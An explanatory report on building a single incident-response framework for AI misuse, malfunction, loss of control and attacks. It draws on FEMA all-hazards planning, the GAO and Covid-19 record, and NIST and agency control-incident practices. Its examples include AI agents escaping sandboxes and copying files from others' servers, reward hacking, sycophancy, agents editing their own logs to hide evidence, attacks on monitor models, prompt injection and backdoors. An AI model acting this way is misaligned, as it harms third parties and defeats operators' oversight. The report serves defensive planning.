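# Single incident-response frameworks for AI misuse, malfunction and loss of control

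## What is an AI incident, and what is an all-hazards plan?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm, or nearly does. Incident response means noticing such an event once it begins, limiting the damage, repairing what broke and trying to make a repeat less likely. Cybersecurity teams do this work for computer systems, and emergency managers do it for floods, fires and epidemics. AI incidents can fall to either group. A chatbot that helps someone steal data looks like a job for a security team, but an AI failure that cuts off a city's electricity also requires emergency managers to open shelters.

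An AI incident may happen because a person used the system to do harm, because the system failed, or because it acted outside its operators' control. Emergency managers faced a similar variety of causes in natural and industrial disasters. They responded with the all-hazards plan, a single emergency plan built on the tasks common to many kinds of hazard, with additions for particular ones. Whether this approach would work for AI depends partly on what "one plan" means, and the phrase has at least three possible meanings.

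### Misuse, malfunction, loss of control and attack

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of workshop slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a state that uses multiple accounts with an AI provider to run offensive cyber operations. The system does not have to malfunction for misuse to occur.

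In a malfunction, an AI system's error or failure causes harm that nobody intended. One of Raunak and Cihon's examples is sycophancy, where a chatbot agrees with its user so readily that it encourages delusions or self-harm. They also include reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its developers' measure without doing what the developers wanted.

Loss of control is the hardest of these terms to define. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) follows the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which uses the term for AI systems that act outside their operators' control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". In one of the paper's scenarios, many AI agents begin to compete automatically for resources and drain an energy supply or a financial market before any human can intervene. The agents need not be hostile, and Gruetzemacher calls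 this accidental loss of control. He uses "adversarial" for cases where an advanced system intentionally undermines human control.

He also notes that researchers have not agreed on the definition, and that other proposals use broader ones. The disagreement has practical effects. Suppose a developer gives an AI agent a coding task inside a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment). The agent finds a way out, logs into a stranger's server and copies some files. Forty minutes later an engineer notices and regains control just by killing the process. This is a control incident, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break limits its operator set. It would become loss of control if the engineer could not stop the agent, for example because copies of it were already running on machines she could not reach.

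Officials can run into problems if they confuse control incidents with loss of control. Calling every escape "loss of control" weakens the strongest available term by applying it to events that end within hours, but officials who wait until the strict definition applies won't hear about the escapes that came before. Some control incidents are also near misses, events that did no serious harm but could foreseeably have done so. Others do real damage even though someone contains them quickly.

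A fourth case is an attack on an AI system. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI system that reads the text follows them. Raunak and Cihon distinguish incidents in which AI is the object, as here, from those in which it is the subject, and NIST plans separate guidance for each. Their working definition of an attack is very close to that of an ordinary cybersecurity incident, and covers anything that jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system, of other systems it enables, or of the information stored on them.

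These four categories can overlap because they are defined by different things. Misuse and malfunction differ in what a person intended, loss of control depends on whether anybody can still stop the system, and an attack depends on the system's role. If a saboteur corrupts a model's training data and the model then gives dangerous medical advice, the hospital sees a malfunction, while the developer eventually sees an attack. Ali Asgary, a professor of disaster and emergency management, encountered this overlap in York University's *We need to prepare for the public safety hazards*, an early attempt to sort AI hazards for emergency managers. He began with intentional and unintentional hazards, decided that these two categories might not be enough, and added AI overtaking human control, which he thought could begin intentionally or unintentionally.

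So an incident may be of more than one kind. Responders work out which kinds apply as part of attribution, which means establishing which system, and which person or organisation if any, was behind an incident. In AI incidents, identifying the system can take as much work as identifying the person or organisation.

### The parts of an all-hazards plan

The standard American description of an all-hazards plan comes from the Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) Comprehensive Preparedness Guide 101. Version 3.0 is titled *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021). FEMA has since moved to version 3.1, which California's emergency office, Cal OES, cites in its *Emergency Plan Review Crosswalk* (2026). The basic structure looks stable, since *Emergency Management 101 Toolkit* (Bernal, Chamorro and colleagues, 2026), written for local governments, describes the same three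 parts.

Floods, wildfires and chemical spills arrive at different speeds and cover different areas, but any of them may lead a city to order an evacuation and open shelters. FEMA points out that the general tasks of evacuating and sheltering people are the same in each case. A city can therefore write one evacuation plan instead of three.

The base plan sets out who leads, who decides and how the plan is activated, whatever the hazard. In FEMA's outline, it covers the concept of operations (how the jurisdiction will act), assignment of responsibilities, direction and control, communications, finance and legal authorities. Bernal and colleagues want senior officials to sign the plan, because their signature gives it legal authority. The base plan should settle who may order a company to switch off a model, and under what law, so that officials don't have to start working this out during an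 emergency.

A functional annex covers one task that many hazards require, such as public warning or evacuation. It names the organisations that carry out the task, what each does before, during and after an emergency, and what resources and powers each brings. The US federal government groups its response work into 15 "emergency support functions", from transportation and communications to energy and external affairs, and many states organise their annexes the same way. Planners can add an annex when they discover a new task, or split one that has grown too large, without rewriting the rest of the plan.

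A hazard-specific annex covers what only one kind of hazard requires. FEMA's rule is that planners should not repeat what a functional annex already contains, so a hazard-specific annex is something like a list of exceptions. FEMA gives the example of mutual aid, the practice of borrowing crews and equipment from neighbouring jurisdictions. The mutual aid annex explains how to do this, and the pandemic annex may add that neighbours might have nothing to lend during a pandemic because they need their crews and equipment themselves.

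All-hazards planning has always allowed for differences between hazards. FEMA's *Guide for All-Hazard Emergency Operations Planning* (1996) already had a chapter on the unique aspects of certain hazards, which FEMA advised handling within the single plan. Opening a shelter, for example, is a task shared across hazards, but much of what happens inside depends on the hazard. According to the guide's table *Typical Content of Hazard-Specific Appendices to Core Functional Annexes*, a shelter might need protection against radiation, special antidotes, food and water for stays of more than 72 hours, or equipment to decontaminate the people who come in.

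By 2021 FEMA had relaxed its position on separate documents. Communities may now write a standalone plan for a particular hazard, as long as the main plan refers to it and explains how the two fit together. For cyber incidents, FEMA's *Planning Guides* help local officials prepare either a separate response plan or an annex.

The 2021 guide comes closest to the AI question in a short passage on terrorism, which FEMA calls "a motivation rather than a mode of attack". If a chemical tank explodes, the town needs firefighters, ambulances and public information whether the cause was a bomb or a bad valve. FEMA's exceptions are mostly police matters: investigation, attribution, and protection from secondary events. Applied to AI, this would mean that misuse and malfunction call for much the same response whenever they cause the same harm.

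I find no fault in that argument for explosions, but it relies on fires not adapting to the response. A person misusing an AI system might adapt, and so might the system. Gruetzemacher treats adversarial and accidental loss of control differently for this reason. He argues that an adversarial system adapts and works against the response, while an accidental runaway stops once someone breaks the links between the systems that feed it.

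### Source control and consequence management

The emergency response to an AI incident involves two kinds of action. Source control means tackling the cause of the harm, for example by closing an account or shutting down a model. Consequence management means dealing with the effects, for example by warning people, treating the injured or restoring a service.

Different people usually fix the cause of an incident and manage its effects. FEMA, for example, describes a power outage annex that leaves out the steps for restoring electricity, which is the utility's job, and concentrates on how the community copes with days or weeks without it. Similarly, a hospital whose AI scheduling system has failed needs its paper backup at once, whatever caused the failure. The hospital can't close an attacker's account at an AI company, which in turn has no way to move patients.

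Consequence management seems easier to share across causes than source control, since a hospital without a schedule has the same problem whatever the cause. Source control depends more on the cause, because closing a criminal's account does not fix a faulty model, and withdrawing a model from every customer is a drastic response to one criminal. FEMA's template fits this division fairly well because it places "assessment and control of the hazard" in hazard-specific annexes, although public warnings and protective actions can appear there too.

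The two kinds of action can also conflict, because source control on a large enough scale would create another emergency for somebody else to manage. For the most severe incidents, Gruetzemacher considers shutting down power and other critical infrastructure to contain an AI system, and he acknowledges that losing power could cut off people's life support.

### The incident-response life cycle

Cybersecurity teams organise their work as a cycle of preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and learning. The current American reference is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (NIST Special Publication 800-61, revision 3), by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025). It replaced a 2012 version that had four phases, and instead uses six "functions" from NIST's general framework for cybersecurity. The phases and functions correspond roughly as follows.

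| Step | Phase in the 2012 version | Function in the 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detect | Detection and analysis | Detect |
| Respond | Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond |
| Recover | Containment, eradication and recovery | Recover |
| Learn | Post-incident activity | Improvement, a category within Identify |

According to Nelson and colleagues, incidents in 2012 were fairly rare and narrow, and a separate team could usually deal with one in a day or two and then discuss it. Incidents now happen often, and recovery can take weeks or months. Lessons drawn only at the end come too late, so in the 2025 version learning runs alongside every other step.

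In the misuse case from earlier, a state runs cyber operations through an AI provider's accounts. Preparation includes deciding which staff have the authority to close accounts or shut down a service. Detection starts when an analyst notices that several accounts behave alike and checks whether this is an incident. In the response, the provider closes the accounts, keeps the evidence and notifies the victims. In the recovery, the victims clean and restore their systems. The provider also uses what it learned to look for similar accounts, preferably during the recovery.

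An escalation trigger is a condition that requires someone to raise the alarm or pass an incident to a higher authority. For example, a company might require the engineer on duty to phone the head of security if an agent contacts an outside machine without permission. A tabletop exercise is a drill in which participants talk through their decisions in an invented incident. Bernal and colleagues recommend these exercises so that officials can practise their legal and leadership duties before a real incident.

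Gruetzemacher extends the cycle to catastrophic loss of control. His steps are detection, verification, containment, "threat neutralization" and recovery, which he matches to the 2012 version. He insists that the last three happen in that order, as they should after an ordinary computer intrusion, because responders who relax containment before eliminating the threat have to start again.

But a cycle that fits both a phishing email and a hostile AI system cannot contain much detail about either. Nelson and colleagues dropped detailed instructions for handling incidents because, they say, the details change too often and vary too much between technologies and organisations for one static publication. They suggest that organisations write their own procedures for the most common types of incident. Agreement on the five steps is therefore weak evidence that the same actions will work within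 each step.

### Three meanings of "a single framework"

A single framework could mean one procedure for every incident, with responders taking the same actions in the same order whether the cause is a criminal, a bug or an agent that has escaped its limits. This is the most demanding claim, and a single pair of causes that require incompatible actions would refute it. Gruetzemacher believes that accidental and adversarial loss of control are such a pair. For accidental cases he wants circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that engineers install in advance and can quickly reset, like the trading halts on a stock exchange. For adversarial cases he wants a planned series of escalating measures that officials authorise one by one. He concludes that one response framework is not sufficient for both. His argument rests on predictions of how such systems would behave, rather than on a record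 of real incidents. It is also compatible with a common plan, since his own scheme takes both types through containment, neutralisation and recovery.

A single base plan with annexes by cause would apply FEMA's model to AI. Leadership, activation, public warning and care for the injured would be common to all incidents, and separate annexes would cover misuse, malfunction and loss of control. Gruetzemacher's two strategies don't count against this approach, because they could go in different annexes. But it works only if the shared tasks make up enough of the work to justify a common plan, and if responders can either choose the right annex in time or do something useful before they know the cause. If how bad an incident gets depends on the first hours and attribution takes months, responders won't know which annex to use when they need it. Planners might then do better to sort the annexes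 by something visible at the start, such as which service has failed.

With *a shared vocabulary and reporting channel*, organisations agree only to use the same terms and send their reports to the same place, while separate teams respond by their own procedures. In NIST's cybersecurity guidance, Nelson and colleagues already aim to provide "a common language" for organisations to discuss their response plans. A common channel also lets people report an incident without knowing its cause. But as long as experts define loss of control differently, two agencies could file the same sandbox escape under different headings, and their counts of such events would differ. A shared reporting form also does not settle who has the authority to act on a report.

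## Why plan for many hazards at once, and has it worked outside AI?

Advocates of all-hazards planning usually give four reasons for it. Different causes often produce the same effects, the next disaster may be one that nobody foresaw, responders often don't know the cause in the first hours, and few places have the staff or practice time for a dozen separate plans. Each reason is open to a serious objection. Much of the evidence comes from American preparations for terrorism after 11 September 2001 and from Britain's experience of Covid-19, though neither was a controlled comparison.

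### Different causes, similar effects

Attacks can require much the same response as accidents or natural disasters. Firefighters, for example, can put out a burning warehouse without knowing whether an arsonist lit it. *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), pairs bombings with accidental explosions, sabotaged dams with floods, and biological terrorism with epidemics. One expert told GAO that responders managed the Pentagon scene on 11 September with five routines they use in all kinds of emergency: those for a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control.

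GAO also tried to measure how much preparing for terrorism overlaps with preparing for other disasters. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had identified the tasks that 15 emergency scenarios would require and grouped the critical ones into 36 capabilities that first responders needed, such as search and rescue. GAO's analysts read DHS's description of each capability and judged that 30 of the 36 applied to natural and accidental disasters as well as terrorism. DHS agreed with the classification. GAO then compared this result with the views of first-responder departments, 69 of which it interviewed across ten states.

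| Area of work | Capabilities | Shared across hazards | Only for terrorism | Departments' view of terrorism and other disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and communications | 2 | 2 | 0 | – |
| Prevention | 5 | 0 | 5 | 29 of 52 said mostly or very different |
| Protection | 5 | 4 | 1 | – |
| Response | 21 | 21 | 0 | 37 of 54 said mostly or very similar |
| Recovery | 3 | 3 | 0 | 31 of 51 said mostly or very similar |

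These figures slightly overstate the case for all-hazards planning. GAO counted a capability as shared if it was not specific to terrorism, even if it was not useful in every emergency. Bomb disposal counted because police squads deal with explosive devices in their ordinary work, and animal health support also counted, though neither would be much help in a blackout. Each capability also counted once, regardless of how much money or labour it takes. The departments, which GAO did not pick at random, were less sure than the analysts. About four in ten of those that answered did not describe recovery as similar, even though all three recovery capabilities are on the shared list.

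DHS officials' stricter estimate was that responders would need to perform about 80% of the tasks whatever the scenario. But 12 of the 15 scenarios were terrorist attacks, and a more varied set would probably have produced more tasks specific to one hazard. GAO also warned that an attack could require more capabilities at once, and more people and equipment for each. Even so, different hazards require a lot of the same work, such as treating the injured, sheltering people and restoring services.

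The objection is that this common work does not include prevention. All five prevention capabilities applied only to terrorism, because police with good intelligence may stop a bomber, while there is no known way to stop a hurricane. The sixth exception was protecting critical infrastructure against attack, and GAO thought much of this was ordinary safety work. Shatterproof glass, for example, protects people from both storms and bombs.

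Defenders of all-hazards planning can reasonably reply that prevention and source control belong in the annexes for earthquakes and bombings, because responders can do little about the cause after the event. But an AI agent may still be running hours into an incident. Stopping it is then part of the response, and possibly the largest part, so GAO's score of 21 out of 21 for response does not carry over to AI. The finding about consequences does carry over, and though narrower, it is still useful to a hospital or a city.

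### Preparing for the hazard that nobody foresaw

Planning from a list of hazards helps only if the list includes the hazard that occurs. A UK House of Lords committee made this argument during the pandemic in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). The government's public list of major risks had grown to 38 entries by 2020, and one witness suspected that officials kept adding to it so that nobody could prove them wrong. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former minister, told the committee that the country needed a general ability to handle the consequences of any disaster. The committee agreed and recommended "generalised resilience" instead of trying to forecast and reduce each risk separately.

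British officials already had a method for part of this. They identified consequences shared by many listed risks, such as loss of power, estimated the largest plausible scale and duration of each, and wrote generic plans from these estimates. Loss of power is a good candidate for such a plan. Jim Hall, an academic who gave evidence to the House of Lords committee, described tests in which 40% of simulated failures in the electricity system brought down other infrastructure that depended on it. A planner who prepares for a long blackout is therefore partly prepared for many other emergencies, including some that nobody has thought of.

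But planners need a scenario to rehearse, and they tend to choose the one they know best or fear most, so a general plan can drift towards a single hazard. The United States had this problem after 2001. Presidential directives in 2003 required DHS to prepare for all hazards, but one also called for a special emphasis on terrorism, and funding followed that emphasis. According to GAO, Congress gave almost $2.4 billion in the 2005 fiscal year to the three largest grant programmes for first responders, all aimed at terrorism, and about $960 million to programmes for all hazards.

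Of the 39 local responder departments that answered a question about DHS's training, exercises and grants, 31 disagreed that these focused on all hazards. Officials in ten departments said they were much more likely to face a hurricane, a flood or a wildfire than an attack with weapons of mass destruction. Yet 61 departments told GAO that their own emergency plans covered the full range of hazards.

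The overlap between hazards limited the harm. State and local officials said they could find everyday uses for most of the equipment and training they received, and DHS promoted such dual use in its grant rules for 2005. So the drift is a fault in how governments fund and practice a general plan. Abandoning the plan would not fix it, because separate plans could be just as lopsided, with a detailed plan for terrorism and a thin one for floods.

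Hurricane Katrina hit the Gulf Coast in late August 2005, a few weeks after GAO finished its report. That September, Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) predicted years of argument over how far DHS's policies had helped or hindered responders. GAO's figures support either side. The grants favoured terrorism, but a hurricane requires the same evacuation, shelter and rescue capabilities as a large attack, and departments could use terrorism money to build them. Katrina is therefore a poor test of whether a general plan works, though it came at an awkward time for DHS, because its planning scenarios, developed by the president's Homeland Security Council, were mostly terrorist attacks.

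### Britain's influenza plan and Covid-19

Before 2020 Britain had prepared mostly for an influenza pandemic. Officials believed the country was well prepared, and an international index in 2019 ranked it second for health security. According to the House of Lords committee, the government's 2017 risk register estimated that pandemic flu could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, and that other new infectious diseases, including novel coronaviruses, could kill up to 100. By 18 November 2021 Britain had recorded 166,730 deaths from Covid-19.

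Both the UK's specialised pandemic plan and its general arrangements failed in the Covid-19 pandemic. In her July 2024 statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report*, the inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, said that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic", which is an argument against plans that fit one hazard too closely. She also found the country ill prepared for any pandemic that disrupted the whole of government and society at once, whichever virus caused it.

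The general arrangements failed partly because Britain assigns planning for each major risk to a lead department, which for pandemics was the Department of Health and Social Care. Charlotte Pickles told the Lords committee that the health department's plans had fundamental flaws and that some other departments had made almost none. Another witness, Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government, said that the Cabinet Office lacked a unit strong enough to bring the departments' work together for ministers. When planners assign a hazard by its cause, the departments that must deal with its effects may conclude that planning for it is somebody else's job. This is probably the best evidence from Covid-19 for a shared base plan.

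The influenza plan had a different fault. NHS Providers (2024), a membership body for health service trusts in England, summarised five flaws that the inquiry found in the UK's approach to assessing risk. Two of them were that planners relied too much on the flu scenario and that they concentrated on coping with the disease instead of preventing its spread. In this report's terms, they planned for consequence management and neglected source control. An all-hazards plan built from the consequences that hazards have in common will tend to neglect source control too, unless someone deliberately corrects it.

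Covid-19 was also less of a surprise than the argument about unforeseen hazards requires. In 2016 health officials ran Exercise Alice, which simulated a large British outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. Participants raised questions about quarantine, protective equipment and community testing that came up again in 2020. A much bigger exercise that year, Cygnus, simulated an influenza pandemic and led to a recommendation for a document setting out what each organisation does. The Lords committee concluded that the government had not properly implemented this recommendation, and that confusion over decisions hampered the early response to Covid-19.

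The remedies address both criticisms. The Lords committee wanted generalised resilience, and also a concept of operations for a pandemic and for each of the other major risks. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that each of the UK's four governments reduce the number of bodies responsible for preparing for the largest emergencies, with a single ministerial committee at the top. The UK government has since updated the Amber Book, its guide to managing a crisis from the centre, to cover decisions in such emergencies. These bodies want common leadership and separate instructions for each hazard, which is close to FEMA's base plan with annexes.

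### Acting before anyone knows the cause

If a town has one plan for accidental explosions and another for bombings, a fire crew on its way to an explosion doesn't know which to follow. With an all-hazards plan, the crew can start work at once. After 2001, some American fire departments also made precautions against terrorism part of their response to any emergency. Officials from five departments told GAO that their crews now followed protocols for entering an incident site and watched for a second device meant to kill responders.

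A general plan can send the wrong specialists. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, the RAND researcher Brian Jackson (2026) gives the example of a widespread power cut caused by an AI system, which could look much like one caused by a large thunderstorm. After a storm, crews clear fallen trees and repair the lines. After an AI failure, engineers may need to shut down the system that is destabilising the grid and then clean up the power company's software. A general outage plan written with storms in mind would send tree and line crews in both cases.

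This drawback cannot be avoided entirely, but it need not be large. The power company could send its line crews and ask its software engineers to check the control systems at the same time, much as the fire departments learned to look for a second bomb. This works as long as the first actions do no harm if the guess about the cause is wrong. It would fail if the crews restored power while the faulty system was still in control, because the outage might start again. So a general plan for AI incidents needs a way to separate the actions responders can safely take before they know the cause, such as warning hospitals about the blackout, from those that should wait for a diagnosis.

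### Scarce people and scarce practice

Most emergency services have too little money and time to prepare separately for every hazard. In GAO's interviews, 48 of the 69 departments reported trouble funding staff, equipment, maintenance or training. Officials liked equipment they could use for several hazards, partly because it would not end up "rotting on the shelf". They also said that using counter-terrorism equipment on ordinary calls kept their staff comfortable and skilled with it, which is a practical reason for sharing that doesn't depend on any theory of hazards.

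Scarce resources can also be a reason against a general plan. Specialised abilities are expensive and easy to postpone, and practice at running an emergency operations centre does not create them. Britain had too little capacity to test for Covid-19 in early 2020 and stopped testing in the community that March. Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher, told the House of Lords committee that the government should have foreseen the need, and could have expanded its own testing or worked with more private laboratories.

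Governments can run short of attention as well as money. Karen Reddin, a lecturer in disaster management who took part in Exercise Cygnus, said that the EU referendum and Brexit left the government with little will to act on the exercise's lessons. A single framework might help somewhat, since officials would have one list of overdue preparations to attend to. It could also make the problem worse if a government treats having a general plan as proof that it has prepared. For AI, the equivalent of the laboratories Britain lacked might be a team that can examine a misbehaving model. A government would have to fund that team separately, however good its general plan was.

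### Carrying the approach to AI

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, made an early case for applying this experience to AI. They assessed how well the US federal government could detect and respond to three hypothetical emergencies. In one, a company uses an AI system to speed up its own AI research until nobody can control the process. In another, a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful model, the numbers needed to run a copy. In the third, users get around the safeguards on a public model and use it to develop biological weapons.

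Wasil and colleagues argue mainly from uncertainty. They think officials should treat AI the way specialists in terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemics treat their own fields, by preparing for events whose nature and timing they can't predict. They accept that researchers disagree about the assumptions behind their scenarios, but think a threat needs only to be plausible for a government to prepare for it.

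They propose both shared and specialised arrangements. A single AI emergency response unit would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers, and at least one hotline would have staff who could recognise an AI emergency. The government would hold regular drills, but it would also write formal plans for specific scenarios, possibly with triggers for activating each one. The hotline would help in their loss-of-control scenario, where worried employees at the company don't know whom to tell or whether anyone would take them seriously. An employee who suspects that model weights have been stolen would have the same problem and could call the same number.

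Wasil and colleagues do not show that one plan would work better than three. Their scenarios are meant as illustrations, and all involve threats to national security. They don't include an ordinary malfunction, such as a hospital system that gives the wrong doses without any attacker or rogue AI involved. It is still an open question whether the same unit should handle that case. This matters because a national security office and a patient safety office would call different people.

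Jackson borrows the idea of a "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Small failures combine in ways no designer foresaw, and the trouble spreads before operators understand it. Companies are now putting AI agents into such systems, and the agents act quickly and sometimes unpredictably. Jackson expects damaging incidents to happen regularly, so he wants countries to invest in resilience as well as prevention. He argues that countries that lose less to AI accidents will keep more of AI's benefits.

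In 2024, the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers, and staff had to repair the affected machines by hand. The failure disrupted air travel, private companies and infrastructure, and Jackson cites estimates of about $13 billion in losses worldwide. No AI was involved, but an airline would have needed the same fallback procedures if an AI agent had crashed the computers.

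Jackson thinks preparation can be shared mainly because most resilience measures don't depend on knowing who or what caused an incident. A firm that can return to manual operation can do so whether the cause was a criminal, a foreign state or its own AI agent. An hourly limit on an agent's orders helps against both errors and attackers who have taken over the agent. He adds that many steps taken after 2001 proved useful for risks unrelated to terrorism, which fits GAO's finding that responders used counter-terrorism equipment in their everyday work.

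Jackson recommends that state and local governments add AI incidents to their existing plans and exercises. He thinks much of their present capability will still apply where the effects are familiar, such as fires, physical damage and power cuts, but expects it to help less with disruption to public information or unrest over jobs lost to AI. Stopping the harm at its source also raises new difficulties. Emergency responders may have clear authority to cut the power to a burning building, but doing the same to a data centre that might be hosting a harmful agent is much harder, legally and technically. Many customers may share the building, and its operator may be unable to tell quickly whose system is responsible.

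Jackson argues for resilience but never claims outright that one plan should cover every AI incident. He relies on analogies and past disasters because nobody has yet tested his case experimentally. He sets aside the most extreme outcomes, such as human extinction, to focus on less extreme but still damaging events. His reasoning is therefore most convincing for malfunctions, misuse and control incidents that a country can survive and recover from. It is less useful against Gruetzemacher's adversarial system, which would keep adapting while people switched to backups.

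## How do incident-response guides divide AI incidents?

Jackson advises state and local governments to add AI incidents to the emergency plans they already have. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House similarly asked NIST to make AI incidents part of the existing doctrine and best practices for incident-response teams, in both government and business. NIST worked on this through 2026, partly with two US security agencies. By November it had kept the life cycle that cybersecurity teams already use and was dividing the accompanying instructions into as many as three documents.

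### Attacks on AI, and harm that AI causes

NIST began with a workshop on 14 May 2026, where Raunak and Cihon asked whether existing guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents differed from other incidents. They proposed that NIST update its cybersecurity guidance to address attacks on AI. For misuse and malfunction, NIST would write new recommendations focused on harm to national security and public safety.

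This division follows the limits of NIST's main guide, SP 800-61. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, reminded the same workshop that the guide is for cybersecurity incidents. That includes an attacker breaking into an AI system, but not a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions, since nobody has broken into a computer or stolen any data.

Misuse can be an ordinary incident for the victim but not for the AI provider. Nelson also lists AI as a deceiver, for example when it helps an attacker write more convincing phishing emails. The company that receives the emails can follow its ordinary phishing procedure without knowing that an AI system helped write them, but the AI provider has to investigate a customer. New guidance on misuse would therefore help the provider more than the victim, at least when the harm is a familiar kind of cybercrime.

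Some examples fall close to the line between an attack on AI and misuse. Raunak and Cihon count model theft as an attack on AI, but they count distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers, as misuse when a hostile group does it to obtain an uncensored version. Both give the group a model it should not have, but theft involves breaking into the developer's systems, while distillation may require only an account and a great many questions.

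Practitioners had fewer doubts about the life cycle. In an abstract that NIST (2026) published for the workshop, Robert Saul, who manages a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, described the four-phase cycle in the older version of SP 800-61 as proven. He also warned that organisations were deploying AI systems faster than they were updating their response plans.

### What counts as a control incident

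In May, control incidents had no category of their own. The closest example was reward hacking, which Raunak and Cihon classified as malfunction. Over the summer, several leading AI companies reported that their models had escaped from test environments. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for such events. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) called them the most detailed federal cybersecurity guidance so far on securing the sandboxes where companies test models.

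NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions". Those actions must also "compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator imposed "to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight". The title uses "super intelligence" because a 2026 executive order directed US agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, as reported by ExecutiveGov, a news site on government contracting.

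Under this definition, an agent that gives a patient the wrong dose while doing its assigned job has malfunctioned but has not necessarily broken a limit. Trivial breaches don't count either, because the actions must be significant. The word "implicit" broadens the definition to include limits the operator never wrote down. This is sensible because nobody can list everything an agent should not do, but it can lead to arguments afterwards about what the operator intended. The agencies reduce this problem by asking operators to state the scope and limits of each task clearly in the agent's instructions.

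The agencies call an action "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. Suppose an agent emails a customer database to a stranger. If it did so because it read a web page with hidden instructions to send the data, this is prompt injection, and the agencies treat the action as instructed by the attacker. They also treat it as instructed if it was triggered by a backdoor, a hidden weakness that somebody deliberately built into the model to make it misbehave on cue. If nobody gave any such instruction, and the agent sent the data as a step towards its assigned task, the email is a control incident. The customers lose their privacy in every case, and investigators may need time to find out what caused the agent to send the data.

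The agencies contrast a control incident, where the AI system is the source, with a cybersecurity incident, where a system or its information is the target. This is close to Raunak and Cihon's distinction between AI as subject and as object. An event can be both kinds of incident, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without anyone telling it to. A control incident need not involve a break-in, and the agencies' examples include agents that move physical machinery, contact outsiders or make financial transactions without authorisation.

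An agent can exceed its limits while using an account that works as the security team intended. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes a research agent that is allowed to inspect code but not to contact the person who maintains it. If the agent writes to that person anyway, a security team looking for stolen passwords will find nothing wrong. This is a good reason to define control incidents separately, since the usual signs of an intrusion could be missing.

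The agencies define a "near-miss" as an event that stopped short of a control incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Some safety experts instead use the term for an event that did no serious harm. Under the agencies' definition, a sandbox escape that hurts nobody can be a full incident, while a test that leaves open an escape route no agent uses might be a near-miss. Counts of near-misses under the two definitions would therefore not be comparable.

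The National Law Review expects these definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits, and expects the voluntary practices to become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably. If so, who instructed an agent could affect who pays for the damage.

### The ten practices, stage by stage

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. CISA was thinking especially of unreleased agents that run with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The five stages are prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies took most of this from SP 800-61 but arranged it slightly differently. In the current version of that guide, NIST treats preparation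 as part of an organisation's general risk management, outside the incident cycle.

**Prepare.** Operators give each agent only the access its task requires and, where they can, limit its network connections to an approved list. They restrict communication between agents to prevent unauthorised coordination. They guard especially against agents copying a model's weights or running a model where nobody is monitoring it. The agencies want operators to assume that agents will often find and exploit configuration mistakes. They also ask for a written, automatically enforced control policy that matches intended responses to defined scenarios. Operators also prepare with drills, a severity scale, outside auditors and a channel for affected third parties to report problems. Senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk before a training run or evaluation starts.

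To detect incidents, operators define what each agent may do and watch for departures. They monitor the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network. They also place "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches something outside its limits. The monitors need protection because an agent that can edit its own logs can remove the evidence. If one AI model monitors another, the monitored model's output might contain an attack on the monitor, so the agencies advise operators to test for this.

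**Respond.** Operators shut down the affected agents automatically and pause similar ones, because the same failure may have occurred elsewhere. They revoke the credentials that the agents reached, rebuild damaged environments and close any hidden route an agent could use to return. Meanwhile, they preserve enough evidence to reconstruct events, including model weights, logs and actions that the controls rejected. People should verify the key facts. If investigators use AI models, some should be from a different family than the model under investigation, presumably because related models may share its faults.

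**Recover.** The operator rebuilds from versions it has verified, repairs or reports the weaknesses that the agent exploited, and checks every control before restarting. One suggested test is to replay the incident to see whether the strengthened controls catch it. Incidents during training need extra care because training changes the model's future behaviour. A careless recovery could reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident or make similar behaviour harder to detect. The agencies call recovery that avoids these effects "training-safe recovery".

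**Report.** Organisations notify those whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not its final target, and give their responders timelines and transcripts. They meet any legal duty to report to the authorities. They can then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA. They should also tell the public what happened, where appropriate, as early as feasible. The agencies list reporting last but intend organisations to follow the practices throughout an incident.

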